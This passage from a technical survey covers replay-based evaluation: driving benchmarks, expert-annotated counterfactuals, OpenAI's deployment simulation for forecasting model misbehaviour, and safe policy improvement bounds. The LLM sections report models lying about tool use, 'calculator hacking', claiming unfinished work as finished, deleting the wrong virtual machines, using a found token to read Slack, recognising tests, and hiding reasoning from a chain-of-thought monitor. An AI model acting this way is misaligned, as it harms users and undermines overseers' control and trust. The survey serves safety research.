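2. A simple simulation moves the car along that plan without letting it replan. Other vehicles react according to fixed rules, while pedestrians repeat their recorded movements. The plan gets a score $s_1$ between 0 and 1. Causing a collision or leaving the road can reduce it to zero, and progress, comfort and distance from danger also count.
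3. The planner then receives images of the same scene from positions around the point the human driver had reached after four seconds. These positions are half a metre apart sideways, up to two metres on each side. Along the road they are five metres apart, over the range the car could have reached by braking or accelerating.
4. The planner makes a new four-second plan from each position $x^i$, and each plan gets a score $s_2^i$.
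5. The final score gives most weight to the positions nearest to $\hat x$, the endpoint of the planner's own first plan:

$$s = s_1 \sum_i \hat w^i s_2^i, \qquad \hat w^i = \frac{w^i}{\sum_j w^j}, \qquad w^i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x^i - \hat x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The images come from Gaussian splatting, a technique that reconstructs a scene from photographs as a cloud of soft-edged blobs and can then show it from a new viewpoint. Cao and colleagues render the images before testing any planner, so every planner gets the same images and a computer can process them in parallel.

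With their setting of $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ and distances in metres, the weights fall off quickly. If the first plan ends between two positions, 0.2 metres from one and 0.3 metres from the other, those positions get 52% and 40% of the weight. Their neighbours on either side share almost all of the remaining 8%.

In the terms of the lemma, the second round replaces some of the baseline's situations with ones close to the candidate's own, but only where an image exists. If a planner changes lanes where the human driver did not, it will usually end up more than two metres to the side, and the benchmark will score it from a position it would not have reached. Because the weights are divided by their total, they add up to 1 however far away the nearest position is, which hides the lack of coverage, as it does with normalised importance weights.

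Cao and colleagues compared pseudo-simulation with the closed-loop simulator nuPlan on 83 planners, 46 of them learned from data. A linear fit on the pseudo-simulation scores explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores ($R^2 = 0.8$), compared with 70% for a test with only one round. Pseudo-simulation ran each planner about 13 times per scene, compared with 80 times in nuPlan.

This is an improvement, but it was measured against another simulator that used the same recordings. Cao and colleagues say they have not shown a correlation with results on real roads. They also chose the weighting and the rule for combining the two rounds partly because those choices agreed best with nuPlan on these planners, so the agreement might be weaker for other planners.

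The comparison also didn't test the images, because nuPlan gives planners the true positions of everything around them. To test the images, Cao and colleagues used a camera-based planner trained only on real ones. It scored 62.3 out of 100 on the real scenes and 61.0 on rendered copies, so the rendering made little difference. Its score fell to 44.2 when it planned from the shifted positions. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the planner's trouble recovering after it leaves the human's path, which a single round of replay would not have shown.

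Better planners have the same problem to a lesser degree. On the benchmark's public leaderboard in March 2026, DrivoR had the highest total score among planners that don't receive true positions. Its score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 99.1 in the first round to 92.3 in the second.

Two plans of four seconds each are still a short test. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the planner can never revise a plan in NAVSIM v2. The benchmark can show whether a planner copes with being half a metre out of place, but not whether it would keep drifting for a minute.

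### How well replay scores predict closed-loop driving

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues compared the published NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores of eight planners. They used the total score from the first version of NAVSIM, which evaluates a single plan among replayed traffic, so their results don't cover pseudo-simulation.

| Planner | Avoiding collisions | Progress | NAVSIM total | Bench2Drive driving score |
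|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 97.8 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |
| Rank correlation with driving score | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.90 | |

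The total score predicted the closed-loop ranking much better than distance from the human path did. But the collision score, which matters most for safety, had the weakest correlation of the four parts that Wang and colleagues tested.

One reason is that all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, so that score barely separates them. Another is that eight planners are a small sample, and the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.45 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9. Leaving out SafeDrive alone would raise the correlation to 0.67. The driving scores also vary by about five points when the same planner repeats the test, which is enough to swap the ranks of Hydra-NeXt and VADv2.

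The Bench2Drive score also measures more than safety. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle scores 60, which is higher than the 50 given to a car that stops halfway without hitting anything. A low correlation between NAVSIM's collision measure and this score is therefore weak evidence that the measure fails to predict collisions. To test that, researchers would have to compare the measure with closed-loop collisions alone.

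SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight but came only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to penalties for driving too slowly. However, they say they report speed separately from the version of the driving score in their comparison, so those penalties can't directly explain the result. Caution could still have lowered SafeDrive's score if it left some routes unfinished.

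The study suggests that small errors grow in a "snowball effect". A car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses about 2% of its progress score in NAVSIM. On a full route, the same car may miss a green light, wait for the next one and eventually run out of time. This is plausible, but the study compares only final scores, so it can't confirm that errors compound this way.

Bench2Drive also has faults. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that its standard controller can ignore the planner's steering and aim the car at the next point on the route. When they prevented this on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while that of VAD, another planner, hardly changed. A car that ignored its sensors and drove towards the next point at a constant speed scored 48.6. UniAD was already last among the eight planners, so its lower score would not change their ranking, but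 Aghajanzadeh and colleagues didn't test the other seven.

For an operator, the more relevant comparison is between versions of one policy. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research that found a consistent relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within one family of models as the developers added data and computing power. The relationship did not hold between families. Replay may therefore be more informative about an update than about a competitor's planner, although the scores of successive versions also tend to be harder to tell apart.

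### Asking people about the actions not taken

Replay shows which action the candidate would choose, but the log has no outcome for that action if the baseline never took it. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) proposes asking experts to estimate the missing outcomes. For example, a doctor looks at a patient's record and estimates what would have happened under a different treatment. Tang and Wiens call this semi-offline evaluation because it falls between using only logs and trying the policy on patients.

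Adding such annotations to the log as extra records gives biased results, even if every annotation is correct. Tang and Wiens illustrate this with two equally common situations. The outcome is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, whatever the agent does, so every policy averages 0.5. The log contains one record of each, both with the baseline's usual action. An expert then correctly annotates the other action in the first situation as 1. The log now has three records, two of them from the first situation, and importance sampling estimates a new policy's average as 2/3 instead of 0.5.

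Operators would probably ask experts about the moments that looked most dangerous, so those moments would be too common in the enlarged log.

Tang and Wiens solve this by giving each logged step a total weight of 1, which the real outcome and its annotations share. The importance weights then use the probability that the log contains information about an action, whether from a real outcome or from an annotation. If experts annotate every action the baseline didn't take, and all actions get equal weight, the estimate for a single step becomes

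$$\hat c = \pi(a \mid s)\,c + \sum_{\tilde a \neq a} \pi(\tilde a \mid s)\, g^{\tilde a},$$

where $c$ is the real cost of the logged action $a$ and $g^{\tilde a}$ is the annotated cost of another action $\tilde a$. In the loading bay, where the baseline always goes slowly, A would go fast half the time. If experts correctly put the risk of a fast crossing at 20%, the estimate for that step is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, which is right. Reweighting the log alone gives 0.

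The experts' task is much harder for longer runs, because they have to estimate everything that would happen if the agent took the other action and then followed the candidate policy, which they may never have seen in use. Tang and Wiens also consider an easier question: what would happen if the agent took the other action once and then returned to the baseline? The answer is the $Q_t(s,a)$ of the performance-difference lemma. Tang and Wiens then use a model fitted to the log to correct for the difference between the two policies.

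The method was tested on a simulator of sepsis patients, with 50 logs of 1,000 runs each. Outcomes ranged from −1 to 1. The last column shows how often the method rated a policy at least as good as the baseline when the policy was worse.

| Method | Typical error | Rank correlation | Worse policies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, no annotations | 0.113 | 0.60 | 34% |
| Annotations added as extra runs | 0.128 | 0.09 | 12% |
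| Shared weights, annotations for the candidate | 0.013 | 0.995 | 4.5% |
| Shared weights, annotations for the baseline | 0.070 | 0.96 | 22% |
| The same, with correction | 0.028 | 0.98 | 4.2% |

Adding the annotations as extra runs made the estimates worse than leaving them out. This method accepted few bad policies only because it also rejected 78% of the good ones. With shared weights, even annotations for the wrong policy helped, and the correction reduced the share of bad policies accepted from 22% to about 4%.

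However, Tang and Wiens generated the annotations from the simulator, sometimes adding random noise, and no doctors took part. The results therefore show what good annotations could do, but not whether people can provide them. Random noise did little harm, but experts may share a bias, such as underestimating the risk of a treatment they rarely use.

*CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) studied biased annotations for single decisions and found that they can make an estimate less accurate than using no annotations. It recommends a doubly robust estimator that uses annotations only to fit its model of outcomes, and uses only real outcomes for the weighted correction. It proves that this estimate is right on average even if the annotations are biased, provided the importance weights are correct and the baseline sometimes takes every action the candidate might take. The loading bay fails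 the second condition, so if experts misjudged the risk there, the log couldn't correct their error.

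## Replaying recorded conversations with a new language model

A developer can give a new model the opening of a real conversation, let it write the next reply, and check that reply for misbehaviour. In one respect, this kind of replay suits chatbots better than cars or robots. If a chatbot makes up a search result, the harm is in the reply itself, so the developer doesn't have to estimate what would have happened next.

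In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI replays recorded conversations with a new model before releasing it. Their method, deployment simulation, is semi-on-policy because the new model writes replies within conversations recorded with the old one.

Developers more often test models on prompts that people wrote or picked to be difficult. Those prompts help find rare, serious failures but give little idea of how often a failure will occur in ordinary use. They can also miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for, and a model may recognise them as tests.

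### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose model $Y$ is in use and model $X$ is the candidate. Deployment simulation has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with $Y$. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have $X$ write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
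4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count how often each one occurs.
5. After releasing $X$, grade its real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecasts.

Step 4 gives $r_c(X \to Y)$, the rate of misbehaviour of kind $c$ when $X$ replies in conversations that users had with $Y$. This rate is the forecast of $r_c(X)$, the rate in $X$'s own conversations after release.

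The grader is a language model, GPT-5 Thinking. It follows the same instructions before and after release, so a mistake it makes consistently affects both rates and doesn't show up as a forecasting error. A forecast can therefore look accurate even if the grader misses much of the real harm.

Each test covers only one reply, which is the usual limitation of replay. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

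### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they reply. The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to learn from their data. They excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so the forecasts apply to ordinary chat.

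Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Eleven involve harmful content or support, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine concern the model's own conduct, such as inventing tool results, presenting a guess as certain, or claiming to be working in the background.

The researchers compared the forecasts with those from two simpler methods. One uses Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already reports results on these in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. For nine of the content categories, they fitted a line relating earlier models' scores on these prompts to their real rates, and used it to predict GPT-5.4's rates. The other method assumes that every rate will match the previous model's.

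The researchers registered their first forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. OpenAI did not have these final forecasts when it decided to release the model. The researchers made all their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

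### How accurate the forecasts were

Knowing whether a problem will get better or worse helps with a release decision. In 13 cases across the three releases, the real rate of a content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

Part of that difference comes from a single category. No model failed any of the Challenging Prompts about extremism, so that method predicted no change for all three releases and was wrong each time. Without extremism, deployment simulation still scores higher, with nine out of ten against seven out of ten for Challenging Prompts, but the sample is too small to be sure how much better it is.

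The forecast rates also look accurate at first. Across 60 forecasts for the three releases, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 6.7 or 15 per 100,000.

A high correlation between forecast and real rates is easy to get, because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others. Across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the real rates have a correlation of 0.88 with the published forecasts and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates. The median error factor is about 1.5 for both the forecasts and the old rates.

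The registered comparison gave a similar result. It scored each forecast by the probability the forecast had assigned to the number of cases researchers later counted. Deployment simulation beat the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. A few common kinds of misbehaviour largely determine that average, and deployment simulation would have had the better average if the fabricated facts category had been left out.

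The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
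| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The real rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. But it also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, whereas they actually became more common. The forecasts were too low in 12 of the 20 categories, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for someone deciding whether to release a model.

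Williams and colleagues point out that deployment simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It beat a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This is encouraging because large changes matter most. But nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, and selecting them afterward guarantees that a forecast of no change will do badly.

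Deployment simulation gave better forecasts of the rates than Challenging Prompts did in six of nine categories and had a better average score ($p = 0.047$). After seeing the results, the researchers found and corrected an error that had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts worse, so they don't treat this test as confirmation of their hypothesis.

### Old conversations or an unrealistic test?

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. An error like this could arise because GPT-5.2's users had different conversations from GPT-5.4's users, or because the test environment differed from the real product.

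After the release, the researchers could separate these by also running GPT-5.4 on openings from its own users' conversations:

$$\frac{r_c(5.4)}{r_c(5.4\to 5.2)} \;=\; \frac{r_c(5.4)}{r_c(5.4\to 5.4)} \times \frac{r_c(5.4\to 5.4)}{r_c(5.4\to 5.2)}$$

The left-hand side is the total error. The middle fraction compares GPT-5.4's real rate with its simulated rate on the same kind of conversations, so it measures the error from the test environment. The right-hand fraction compares two simulations that differ only in whose conversations they use, so it measures the error from using off-policy openings.

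The test environment accounted for most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so it must have contributed a factor of at least eight to the error for calculator hacking.

This result is surprising because replay works poorly for unfamiliar situations in driving. One likely reason is that each test covers only one reply, so the new model can't take the conversation in a new direction. The releases were also only a few months apart and served much the same purpose. Williams and colleagues warn that people might use a model with very different abilities or tools differently, which would make old conversations a poorer guide.

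The researchers suspect that the main fault was a mismatch between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves real users, which they have since fixed. If they are right, this is good news, because engineers can correct a faulty test environment before release, even though they can't collect the new model's conversations with real users in advance.

More recent conversations might also help, because the study sampled from a long period and the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during those deployments, so changes in users' conversations may not be the only cause of this variation.

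### Finding a new kind of misbehaviour

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their automatic search on a simulation of that release and found that it would have revealed the problem beforehand. The simulation used the openings of conversations with GPT-5, which shows that old conversations can expose a fault the old model didn't have.

This is only one example, though, and the fault was fairly common. It was also the only significant new misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developers intended) that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic from these releases, so they had no other case on which to test the search.

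For GPT-5.4, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations after release and found no new kind of misalignment. They conclude that any new kind occurred in at most about one reply in 35,000. This conclusion depends on their assumption that the search would find any kind that occurred at least ten times. At a rate of one in 35,000, they would expect 20 cases in the sample, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten.

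Much rarer failures need other methods. OpenAI does not expect these simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Whether the model can tell it is a test

A test is less informative if the model recognises it, because the model may then behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues used three methods to check whether GPT-5.2 recognised tests. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each run came from real use or a test. They also ran two automatic monitors on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying. One looked for statements that the model was being tested for alignment, and the other looked for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

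| Source of the runs | Judged to be a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Traditional alignment tests | 100% | 1.2–26.8% | 62–76% |
| Traditional capability tests | 99–100% | 0% | 0.8–29% |

On all three measures, the simulated runs were much closer to real conversations than to alignment tests. The separate copy usually recognised traditional tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

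These are good results for replay, but GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations in which it had written the earlier replies. A candidate model has to continue conversations in which another model wrote them, and it might notice the difference. The average could also hide a problem if the model suspects a test mainly in the few conversations where it could do serious harm.

### Agents that use tools

Replay is harder when a model does more than write text. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, such as reading files, running programs or sending network requests. Each result depends on the state of the outside world at the time, which may be impossible to rebuild exactly. An unreleased model also cannot safely act on live systems, where it might delete data or leak secrets.

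Williams and colleagues instead had another language model make up the results of the tool calls. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's own staff, and gave the tool simulator four aids:

- the original run, so that it can return the same result when the new model makes the same call
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it can run commands safely
- a database of past tool calls and their results
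- read-only access to network services

The original run also helps the simulator reproduce failures such as a lost connection, which matter because unexpected failures often lead models to misbehave. The original run helps less when the new model approaches the task very differently, which is the same coverage problem that limits other uses of logged data.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 two endings to the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

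The judge had easily recognised crude simulations, so the improvement is probably real. Still, simulated endings can look realistic even if misbehaviour occurs in them more or less often than in real use. A better test is to run an old model in the simulator and compare its misbehaviour with what it did in real use. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the simulated and real rates matched "just about, within error bars". The same simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would be worse in most categories.

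### Use in later releases

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a better comparison, which ran both GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on GPT-5.5's conversations and compared the two simulated rates. As in other comparisons between two policies, this cancels distortions that affect both models equally, but not a fault that affects only the new model's behaviour.

In ordinary chat, the simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and harmful mental-health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It also predicted about 30% fewer false claims of finished work and showed no calculator hacking. OpenAI decided that the increase in sexual content did not materially change the model's overall risk.

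OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing many categories. With 20 categories, this could produce up to two false positives on average, so some of the smaller predicted changes may not be real.

OpenAI also ran GPT-5.5 on its own conversations to check the simulator. The median error factor was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the larger errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

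However, OpenAI could not check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. This check, the fifth step, makes a developer accountable for its forecasts. Improving the simulation is sensible, but a developer can keep a working copy of the old simulation and graders until the check is done.

OpenAI grades coding agents' misbehaviour by severity. Level 3 means an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when its staff used the model. In one case, a user asked the model to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it cleared out three others without asking, and may have destroyed unsaved work.

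This is some of the best evidence for the method on agents, but some of the replayed tasks came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself, so the simulation was partly on-policy, which makes prediction easier. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one only 42% of the time, so the simulator was less convincing than in the earlier study.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger comparison, in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol completed the same 54,218 internal coding tasks in simulation. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs at level 3 and 73 of Sol's. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Astra also had fewer minor flags, but more flags for searching for credentials. In one of its serious cases, while investigating duplicate notifications, Astra found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

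One reason to doubt that Astra is really twice as safe is that its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI removed every task where either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. This filtering helps, but it can't remove cases where the model suspected a test and didn't write it down. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

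The other reason for doubt is that the monitor relies on the model's chain of thought to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things there, so some of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour the monitor no longer detects. Checking the forecast against real use wouldn't reveal this if the same monitor graded both.

### Replay with public conversations

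All these tests used OpenAI's private traffic, so outside researchers cannot repeat them. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let their chats be published without their names.

GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less. This is better than chance, but too unreliable for a decision about a single category.

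Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. When they ranked the models separately for each kind of misbehaviour, the simulated and real rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. Replaying the old conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its real rate, although the models in the original chats were years older than GPT-5.1.

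Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error factor for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, because a reply alone often doesn't show whether the model was unsure.

WildChat is a poor substitute for agents' traffic. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for the six categories of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and fabricating facts. That figure can't be on the same measure as the average of 3.6, because the average covers eight categories including those six, but the forecasts for the six were clearly worse.

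A public collection also allows comparisons between companies, which do not share their private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag anything it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in artificial conversations. For these models, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.97.

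Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common faults, such as poor refusals and made-up facts, may largely determine how models rank both in everyday conversations and when the stakes are high. If so, similar rankings may not show that everyday conversations can predict high-stakes behaviour. The two researchers also warn that an OpenAI model acting as judge may be lenient towards other OpenAI models. Using an older OpenAI model as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but this check would not reveal a bias that both judges share.

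## Deciding when a candidate may replace the running policy

OpenAI used replayed conversations to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave, but a forecast can fall within a limit by luck. If OpenAI had set a limit of 200 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies, the forecast of 127 would have met it even though the actual rate was 322.

The usual way to allow for luck is an upper confidence bound. From the data, the operator computes a number $U$ that the candidate's true expected cost exceeds with probability at most $\delta$, and deploys the candidate only if $U$ is within the cost limit $\ell$:

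$$\Pr\big(J_C(\pi) > U\big) \le \delta, \qquad \text{deploy only if } U \le \ell.$$

An unsafe candidate can then pass only if the bound is wrong. Suppose the delivery robot's limit is 0.05 near misses per trip, and the estimate has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. A candidate whose true rate is just over 0.05 would pass about half the time if the operator compared the estimate itself with the limit. If the operator compared a 95% bound with the limit instead, the candidate would pass 5% of the time. But a safe candidate with a true rate of 0.04 would then fail about three times in four.

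The 5% is the chance that a given unsafe candidate passes, not the share of approved candidates that are unsafe. If developers test 90 unsafe candidates and 10 safe ones, and half of the safe ones pass, they may approve five safe policies and four or five unsafe ones. A bound also covers only chance errors in the data, not a mismatch between the test environment and the real product.

### Testing on data set aside

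*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) builds this rule into a training algorithm, HCPI. A candidate passes if a lower bound on its expected reward reaches a level that the user chooses. HCPI uses a fifth of the logged runs to pick one candidate, then tests it on the other four fifths using importance weights. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the baseline policy keeps running.

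Splitting the data avoids the bias of choosing and testing a candidate on the same runs. If developers tested two candidates on the same runs and released whichever passed, either test could wrongly pass its candidate, so the error rate could reach $2\delta$. With thousands of candidates, the bound would be too loose to be useful.

Thomas and colleagues compared three ways to compute the bound. One is strictly valid as long as the environment doesn't change, but it is very cautious. The other two are approximate. One of these is a t-test, and the other is a bootstrap, which estimates the error by resampling the logged runs. On the Mountain Car task, the strict bound allowed an improvement after 900 runs, or after 400 when cross-validation limited how far the candidate could move from the baseline. The bootstrap needed as few as 50 runs. All three methods were set to allow a 5% error rate,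 but they wrongly approved a policy in under 0.6% of cases on this task.

HCPI's candidates start from the baseline, but a policy trained elsewhere may behave quite differently from it. In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022) tested bootstrap bounds on Mountain Car with candidates that had improved independently of the policy that produced the data. Normalised importance sampling never showed that a candidate had overtaken that policy. A fitted model and a doubly robust estimator did, but bounds based on a fitted model inherit the model's bias where data are thin.

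In 2019, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues) extended the test to any harm that a user can measure. It calls an algorithm Seldonian, after a fictional character, if it satisfies

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the policy the algorithm returns, and $g$ is positive when that policy does unacceptable harm. The user defines $g$ separately from the reward, so the algorithm can't accept harm in exchange for better performance.

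Thomas and colleagues tested their Seldonian algorithm on an insulin calculator for people with type 1 diabetes, using a detailed simulator of human metabolism. The user defined harm as an increase in low blood sugar. In 200 trials, the algorithm never returned a policy that increased low blood sugar, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm often returned harmful policies, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The guarantee does not cover harms the user did not define. Thomas and colleagues also say the example does not show that their learned policies are ready for patients.

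### Staying close to the baseline

Another approach allows changes only where there is enough data to judge them. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposed SPIBB, which counts how often each action appears in each situation in the log. If the count is below a threshold $N$, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. Otherwise, it can choose whatever looks best under a model fitted to the log.

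The baseline never goes fast in the loading bay, so a policy trained with SPIBB would never go fast there either. If candidate A followed this rule, its near misses would fall from 0.19 to 0.09 per trip, which is a large improvement but still over the limit. SPIBB guarantees only that, with high probability, the new policy's expected reward is not much lower than the baseline's, so the guarantee doesn't cover near misses unless the reward penalizes them.

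The theoretical threshold is also impractically high. *More for Less* (2023) rearranges SPIBB's guarantee to give the number of records it needs. In a grid with 25 squares and four moves, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a 5% error rate, each move in each square needs about 33 million records. That guarantees a loss of no more than a tenth of the largest possible return, before any credit for the improvement the model predicts. Laroche and colleagues instead treat $N$ as a setting to tune. In their tests, SPIBB did better than the alternatives both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. HCPI's best results came when they allowed it a 90% error rate, which shows how rarely its stricter versions approved anything useful.

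Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, limits the size of each change instead. It estimates a new policy's cost in the same way as replay, by taking the new policy's choices in situations the old policy reached. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that meet the estimated cost limit and have an average KL divergence from the old policy of at most $d$. The true cost satisfies

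$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le \ell + \frac{\sqrt{2d}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest average extra cost of the new policy in any one situation.

This limits how far an update can exceed the cost limit, but any update may still exceed it. With the common settings $d = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the excess can be up to 1,400$\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, that is 140, which is more than the total discounted cost of a run in which every step has a cost of 1 (100). CPO also learns by running each new policy in the environment, so an update that breaks the limit causes real harm.

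### Dejavu's test

Dejavu is the test that Tangri and Calliess use in their cycle of training, freezing and certifying candidates. It scores each of the baseline's real trips by multiplying each cost by a capped importance weight and adding up the results, then uses the scores to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's cost. The operator doesn't have to fix the number of trips in advance. They collect baseline trips in batches, update the bound after each batch, and promote the candidate as soon as the bound is within the limit. They refuse the candidate if the budget of trips runs out, or if the candidate looks unlikely to pass within that budget.

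The score of a trip $\tau$ is

$$X(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1} \min\big(\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_t,\; \rho_{\max}\big)\, c_t.$$

Dejavu scores each trip by per-decision importance sampling, with the cumulative weight capped at $\rho_{\max}$. The cap sets a maximum score per trip, $w$, which the bound depends on. For runs without a natural end, Dejavu adds an allowance for harm that may occur after the recording stops.

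The bound comes from a series of imaginary bets, as in Chen and Weng's method, but these bets run in only one direction. Let $Y = X/w$, which lies between 0 and 1. For each possible average $m$, the wealth starts at 1 and changes after every trip:

$$K_n(m) = K_{n-1}(m)\,\big(1 + \lambda_n\,(m - Y_n)\big).$$

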